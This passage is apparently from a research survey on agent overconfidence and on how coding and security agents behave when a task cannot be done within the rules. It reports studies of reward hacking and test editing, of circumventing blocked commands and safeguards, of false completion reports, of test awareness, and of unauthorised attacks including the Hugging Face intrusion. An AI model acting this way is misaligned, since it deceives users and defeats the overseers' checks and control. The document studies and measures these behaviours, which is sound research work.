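A task may be possible in principle but beyond a particular agent. Researchers test whether a model recognises such tasks by asking it how likely it is to succeed and comparing its estimates with the results. The estimates may be too high or too low on average. They may also fail to separate the tasks the model completes from those it doesn't. A common measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

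In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it when estimating before the attempt, and could inspect the proposed solution when estimating afterwards.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | Separation before | Separation afterwards |
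|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Separation was slightly better before the attempt than after it for all three models, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raises a model's confidence. But the sample is small, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so even its advantage over guessing is uncertain.

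Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates less inflated. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, this lowered the estimates for successes and failures about equally, so it didn't help identify the failures.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested on 1,140 short Python tasks was overconfident, although most models' estimates separated successes from failures better than chance. They also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 longer programming tasks. Only four models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

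Both studies found that estimates can change during a task without becoming more informative. The Claude Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues grew more overconfident as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell almost as much in failed runs as in successful ones.

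All these programming tasks have solutions, so the studies don't measure whether a model would give an impossible task a probability near zero. They do show how poor estimates affect decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. They chose tasks of which the model could do about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts in response to its losses and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

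The corridor agent that had to choose between walking to cell 5 and calling for help would have the same difficulty. It should call for help whenever its chance of reaching the cell is below 0.3. Before starting tasks on which it succeeded 22% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. An agent with similar estimates would almost never call for help.

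## Tests of what language-model agents do when a task cannot be done properly

An agent that doesn't recognise an infeasible task may still behave honestly, working until it runs out of time and then reporting that it failed. The false continue rate used by Cheng and colleagues doesn't distinguish this agent from one that breaks a rule to make the task look finished. To tell them apart, researchers use tasks on which any apparent success must be a violation. Most of these are programming tasks, because automatic tests grade the code, and code can pass them without doing what the user asked. Passing in this way is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way that violates the intended one.

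### A test that contradicts the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks. Suppose the specification describes a function that doubles a number, and one test requires f(2) to be 4. The one-off version changes that test to require 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second that requires 5, so f(2) would have to be both 4 and 5. Agents had instructions to put the specification first and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes every test must therefore have broken an instruction, so the cheating rate is the share of runs that pass every test.

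In a similar corridor task, the agent would be told to stop in cell 4 but get credit only for stopping in cell 5. Either demand is feasible alone in the open corridor, but no agent can meet both, however the walls and doors are arranged.

A language model wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent repairs a bug in a real software repository, the researchers ran each altered set of tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code. They discarded the alteration if either passed, which happened for 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. This left 349 repository tasks. They also used 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench, but couldn't check these the same way because the problems had no standard solutions.

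GPT-5, the strongest of the 2025 models compared, cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks, 54% of the conflicting repository tasks and 2.9% of the one-off short problems.

The cheating rate measures the ability to cheat as well as the willingness, since an agent that tries to get around a test and fails counts as honest. More capable models generally had higher rates, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a complicated repository even to cheat on a task in it.

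Some of the one-off violations may be honest misreadings. Programmers often treat tests as a more exact statement of what a customer wants than the written description, so a model might take the altered test as a correction to the description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 defended code that contradicted the specification by calling it "backward compatibility", and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

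This explanation is less convincing for the conflicting version, where the tests contradict each other. Even there, a few tasks may leave a nearly honest way to pass. In one published example, the tests require an error message to match two different names, so a message containing both would pass. That message would be slightly wrong, because the specification asks for only one of the names.

### Stricter wording and a way to stop

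Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting short problems. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but an agent could not do both without cheating. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically and, if any were flawed, to stop and explain why. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. For o3, another OpenAI model, it fell from above 85% to 33%.

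Both models stayed above 85% when the instructions no longer demanded passing all the tests but still forbade modifying them. They improved greatly only when the instructions told the agent what to do about a bad test.

Wording mattered less on the repository tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks under a looser prompt and 54% under a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 55% and 50%. The test program also worked against the instruction to stop by requiring a fixed number of turns and sending the agent feedback after each failed submission. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary repository tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

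The researchers then gave agents a phrase they could use to flag a task for a human and end the run immediately. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option reduced success on ordinary tasks only slightly.

Part of this drop may occur only because agents can't cheat after ending their run. A better test would let agents continue after reporting a problem.

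### Reporting tools and whether agents use them

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine programming problems. The problems have correct solutions, but their checkers are faulty. Some checkers reject valid answers and others contain wrong reference data, so an agent could do the work properly and still fail. Some agents got a tool for reporting such faults to an independent authority, some got a written policy against reward hacking, and some got both. Each condition had 360 runs.

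| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against it | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Written policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

Agents could continue after reporting, but 152 of the 154 runs with a report involved no reward hacking. This suggests that the benefit of reporting doesn't depend on ending the run. The share of correct solutions was 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference well within the statistical error, so the reports didn't come from agents giving up on the work.

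Agents often noticed a fault without telling the user. In 797 of all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments, but they mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 213 runs.

The tool's effect is hard to separate from the advice that came with it. Its instructions said that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so they gave agents a rule as well as describing the tool. Agents used the tool in 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models, both Gemini models, had any violations. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a higher violation rate with either measure alone than with neither.

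The definition of reward hacking was also strict. It included any change to the test files, even in the 70 runs where the agent also submitted a correct solution. A user who cares only about the final code might not object to some of those runs.

### Newer models on contradictory tasks

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven repository tasks from the conflicting set, using three combinations of instructions and tools for each model. In the 46 runs where agents received only the contradictory task, none edited the protected tests.

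Each model had only two to seven runs per combination. Gemini had no violations in a total of ten such runs, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%.

We also can't compare this result directly with GPT-5's 54%. Zhang's agents read at the start that the tests contradicted each other and that no change to the source code could satisfy them. Zhang's study therefore tests what an agent does once it knows that a task is infeasible, not whether it can find that out. The agents could also stop or escalate to a human at any point. Zhang counted only edits to the protected tests, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted every run that passed.

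The wording of the instructions still affected how the runs ended. Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all 13 runs where the instructions made the tests off-limits. It escalated in none of the seven runs where the instructions, adapted from ImpossibleBench, told it to stop if a test was flawed. Users who want to hear about a flawed test may need to ask the agent to report it as well as stop.

Zhang also tried messages that might tempt an agent to edit the tests. Agents made no edits when told that another agent had edited the tests, whether or not they were also told that it had been punished. When a forged message claimed that a person had authorised the edit, agents made three edits in 52 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made two and Gemini made one, which it undid on the next turn.

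Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used much larger samples, running 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The tasks were short problems from ImpossibleBench, most with one wrong expected value in their tests. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

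When these agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams of 4 and 16, the rate was 33% in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that received this sentence broke the rule in 30 of 68 runs. Team agents that had neither the sentence nor any earlier work to look at broke it in 4 of 68.

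These two groups differ both in whether the agents were in a team and in whether they had the sentence. But single agents without the sentence had a rate of only 7% in the earlier experiment, so the sentence probably explains most of the gap. The sentence only described how the system would score the work, and didn't change the problem or lift the rule.

After seeing the system accept a teammate's violation, 94% of agents broke the rule, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted violation. But Vaid tested only one Claude model, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' violations far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the version and the setting.

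### Does infeasibility cause the violations?

An agent may break rules because the task leaves it no honest way to succeed, or it may take shortcuts anyway, with impossible tasks only making this easy to detect. The cheating rate reported by Zhong and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that passes an ordinary task may have done so honestly or by cheating. A monitoring model flagged some runs on ordinary repository tasks, and when Zhong and colleagues checked these runs by hand, most contained real violations.

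In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts that agents didn't need. Seven agents built models to predict a value from a table of data, aiming for the best score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test set. Two language-model judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Agents can therefore commit violations even when a task is feasible. Adding a rule against such shortcuts reduced the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4.

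The rates of reward hacking in the three tasks also seem to be evidence against infeasibility as a cause. In two of the tasks, an agent could make honest progress by learning a real pattern, and the judges found reward hacking in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs. In the third, they found it in only 16.3% of runs, even though the labels were coin flips and no honest method could be expected to do better than 50%.

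That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tasks differed in more than feasibility. In the third task, agents often used the public answers while exploring, but the judges counted a violation only if it affected the submitted solution. The judges also disagreed most on this task, finding violation rates of 11.7% and 21.0%. The goal was also graded rather than pass/fail, so an agent that predicted coin flips with 50% accuracy would score poorly but still have a result to submit. Prasad and colleagues also set unattainable targets in small pilot runs on a different task, and saw no clear cheating.

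Impossible tasks can raise the measured rate of rule-breaking without changing an agent's tendency to cheat. Suppose an agent solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and breaks a rule on half of the tasks it can't solve. It will break a rule on 10% of ordinary tasks and 50% of impossible ones, though it responds to failure the same way in both. Gomez found almost no reward hacking on nine comparison problems with working checkers, which fits this account. The result also fits the view that a faulty checker provokes violations, since agents could pass the comparison problems by solving them.

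In one of Vaid's experiments, all the agents faced a faulty test, but some also saw that six honest teammates had failed it. Of the agents that saw these failures, 14% broke the rule, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The task was equally impossible for both groups, so the evidence that honest work would fail increased violations.

A note plainly stating that the test was faulty had the opposite effect. Among agents that saw an accepted violation, it reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both kinds of message suggest that correct code will fail. The note also implies that people know about the fault, so an agent has less reason to treat failing the test as failing the task.

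Infeasibility is best seen as one contributing cause of shortcuts and rule-breaking, because agents also took shortcuts on feasible tasks, and many agents given an impossible task broke no rule. With the same problems and the same prohibition, one sentence about how the system accepts code had a much larger effect than the faulty test alone. OpenAI's review of the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, which Gomez quotes, similarly lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

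### When the obstacle is practical

Users are more likely to ask for something that is impossible because a part is missing than to write a test that contradicts their own instructions. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) studied tasks with a missing part. Agents had to set up software so that its tests would pass, but the software needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent made a stand-in for the package or changed the tests.

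Matter built a simple agent to compare different instructions and ran it with two models on two such tasks. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests.

| Addition to the baseline instructions | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
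| Policy that names stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt, with an instruction to stop | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

The first row doesn't show disobedience, because the baseline instructions asked for passing tests and didn't forbid stand-ins, which programmers often use while testing. The count also depends only on the test result, so an agent that openly described its stand-in would count the same as one that hid it. The rows with an explicit rule are better evidence of how agents behave when they know what is forbidden.

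Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. Matter took the tool from Gomez's study without adding a category for missing packages, so agents may not have seen it as relevant. Under the direct rule alone, Qwen made the tests pass in three runs. In the other 13, it obeyed the rule but kept working until the step limit. With both the rule and a reporting tool that ended the run, it reported the problem in 15 runs and reached the limit in one. Matter didn't test the rule and tool together without the automatic ending, so we don't know how much the ending contributed.

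These measures didn't make the agents refuse work they could do. On a comparison task where everything they needed was available, both models succeeded in every run and reported no problem. However, this was only one feasible task, and it was easy for these agents.

The same approach was harder to apply to existing systems. Matter gave two published setup agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, the direct rule and a way to report. Both agents ran Qwen. With Repo2Run, the tests still passed in all 16 runs. That number fell to 13 when the agent could report through a tool call, and to zero when Matter also replaced the system's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to make the tests pass. With SetupX, the number of passing runs fell from 15 to seven with the rule and a text command for reporting, and to zero with the tool call.

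An agent can also reinterpret a rule until its plan seems to comply. In an earlier experiment with SetupX, 15 of 24 runs contained a stand-in even though a rule prohibited them. One agent recalled the rule, failed to find the package, and then described making its own version as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Such written reasoning may not be what caused the action, but it shows that the agent had read the rule.

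Matter's and Vaid's results together suggest that instructions affect GPT-5.6 Luna's behavior more than the kind of obstacle does. When Luna agents working alone were given a contradictory test, a rule and permission to abort, 7% broke the rule. When a package was missing, Luna produced a stand-in in all 16 runs where nothing forbade it, and in none where the prompt forbade it and told the agent to stop. The tasks and prompts differ too much for a precise comparison.

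Practical obstacles are also harder to recognise than contradictions. An agent can find a contradiction by reading the specification and the tests, but after a failed download it may not know whether the package is out of reach, the server is briefly down, or a copy exists elsewhere. Persistence is sometimes right. When Matter removed necessary parts from three real repositories, SetupX recovered all of them from public sources, which an instruction to stop at the first missing part would have prevented.

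A practical failure can also bring normally compatible rules into conflict. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes deployed agents that must help the user, keep some data private and avoid sending the user elsewhere. When the system behind them fails, there may be no response that satisfies every rule, even without a deliberate attack. Some agents then made things up, and in the extreme case an agent pretended to have crashed.

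A robot that can't get a parcel past a locked door can't pass an accurate check of the doorstep, but it can still mark the parcel as delivered. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues tested similarly reported failed tasks as complete. Coding tests that count only passing runs would miss such false reports, because the work still fails the test.

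## Infeasible goals in real benchmarks and deployed systems

ImpossibleBench deliberately makes tasks impossible by altering their tests, so it is known which tasks are impossible. Other benchmarks contain impossible tasks that were meant to be solvable. Failures on these tasks count like any others, so the score understates what the agent can do.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench builds its tasks from problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original problem report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. To succeed, the agent must write code that passes tests the unrepaired code fails, without breaking anything that worked before. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

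The best score later rose by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

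- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests would run only if the solution included a function named `get_annotation`.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered that bug and two others.
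- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In program synthesis terms, a task whose tests depend on a name the description doesn't give is satisfiable but not realizable. The original programmers' code passes the tests, but an agent with only the description would have to guess the name, so it can't guarantee a pass.

If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be nearly perfect. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them was feasible because the model had memorized a parameter that the tests required, called `edit_only`. Its written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

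OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so adding a fixed amount would not correct the score.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

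### Faults in both directions

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it for its public dashboard and, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, called it a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken.

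An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

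A "broken" task can still be feasible. Some tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the review agents in 4.1%. Without these tasks, about 25% of the benchmark by the engineers' count, or 23% by the agents', has faults that mostly make success harder. If no model could pass any of those tasks, the best possible score would be 75% or 77%. The top score was 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some of them.

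They may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered them, or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

The audit also affects the overconfidence results of Kaddour and colleagues, who took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Faulty tests may have rejected some correct solutions, which the study would have counted as failures. If this happened on 30 of the 100 tasks, the most extreme case, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would be 65% instead of 35%, compared with its average estimate of 73%. Gemini 3 Pro's would be 52%, compared with an estimate of 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5's would be 57%, compared with an estimate of 61%. All three models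 would still be overconfident, though perhaps by much less than the study reported.

OpenAI ran both audits, and its own models compete on these benchmarks. It published examples with task names in the first audit, so outsiders can check those cases.

### One set of runs, three estimates

Cheating creates the opposite problem, because an agent can appear to complete a task that it couldn't do under the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the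 expected answer.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, with three honest successes, two honest failures and five runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

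Each rule measures a different goal. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets the required result by any means. The first rule can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to succeed honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating makes the model look too capable if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

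METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Even the ranking of models depends on how cheating is treated, since Claude Mythos Preview's estimated horizon of at least 16 hours is above Sol's first estimate and far below its third.

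METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, and that it had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information.

### Developers' tests of impossible and blocked tasks

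Developers also test their own models on tasks that cannot be completed within the rules. *Reward Hacking* gives the share of impossible tasks on which two models cheated. It is a set of notes on the system card, or report on abilities and safety, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Tasks and instructions | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, no rule against cheating | 37.5% | 45.0% |
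| Impossible coding, with a rule | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer use, neutral instructions | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Impossible computer use, with a rule | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The rule reduced Mythos Preview's cheating in both coding and computer use. With the rule, Opus 4.6 cheated less often in coding but more often in computer use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in several situations where an agent meets an obstacle. All figures below are for the highest reasoning setting.

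| Situation | Behaviour counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety reviewer has blocked a command | Retrying it or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error forbids the next step | Finding another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A security problem is extremely hard or impossible | Attacking a decoy outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| The search tool is unavailable | Not admitting this in the final message | 77.8% | 1.6% |

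OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in the first test Astra accepted the block even when it could not complete the task without the forbidden command. In the second test, however, it worked around about one warning in five, although most of these situations had low stakes.

The third test uses ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and hid a second string in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Astra doesn't seem to have achieved its result by giving up early, which would let an agent avoid every violation. It solved 1.3% of these problems legitimately, compared with 0.3% for Sol in an updated version of the test, and 42.4% of the ordinary benchmark, compared with Sol's 30.3%.

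Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Sol's rate of attacking the decoy is 55.4% in the card's main text, 48.2% in the launch announcement and 59.6% in the updated test. The card's main text also puts Sol's failure rate with the broken search tool at ten times Astra's, but it is nearly 50 times Astra's in the table, whose figures come from a later appendix. Astra does better by either comparison, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

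OpenAI also measured how often the models made false claims in coding tasks, such as claiming work they hadn't done or checks they hadn't made. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest reports, so the rates don't estimate how often either model misleads users in normal work. The deception tests also left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in OpenAI's products.

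### A zero that didn't carry over

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in a different simulation of difficult security problems. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports in the card that Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. In some runs, it wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project or invented identities to win its developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

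Astra's rate of zero on OpenAI's decoy test therefore doesn't mean it always stays within bounds when a problem is too hard. OpenAI points out that the test covers only two kinds of planted service. It says it didn't build decoy environments specifically to train Astra for this test, but that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

Astra's reasoning also makes both results harder to interpret. In the decoy test, it often considered whether the problem was deliberately impossible. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work. In the AISI simulation, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be fake, which could have made it more willing to attack, since attacking a fake target does no harm. AISI was still investigating how much this suspicion affected the results.

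Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Developers also choose which tests to run and publish. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures come from different tasks with different definitions of failure, so we can't use them to rank the two companies' models. OpenAI's launch announcement includes a score of 100% for Astra on "Impossible ExploitGym" without explaining what the score measures.

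### The Hugging Face incident and everyday coding

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says that difficult ExploitGym problems were "at the heart" of the incident. The incident shows that agents can take serious unauthorised action after a difficult assignment, but not how much the difficulty contributed. A comparison with agents given easier problems and the same access would have helped to measure this.

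In later tests on similar problems, 43% of sampled Sol runs included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with less than 4% for Astra. Sol's reasoning therefore often extended to resources outside its assigned task, which is consistent with the incident but doesn't establish its cause.

To test the models on more ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Sol and Astra continue it while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). The rate of less serious flags, including those for overstated success, was 19.46% for Sol and 13.62% for Astra.

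Some of the difference may come from what the monitor could detect, because it judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

In two of the published examples, Astra got around a restriction to do what a user asked. In one, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version, so Astra added an exception to the safeguard. In the other, a user wanted fake accounts added to a test workspace. When the normal method was denied access, Astra used an administrator's connection to write the accounts directly into the database.

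OpenAI didn't report how many of the 54,218 tasks were infeasible, so readers can't tell from the flag rates whether infeasible requests led to more violations than feasible ones. Even in these two examples, the goals may have been feasible, since Astra could have asked the user for permission.
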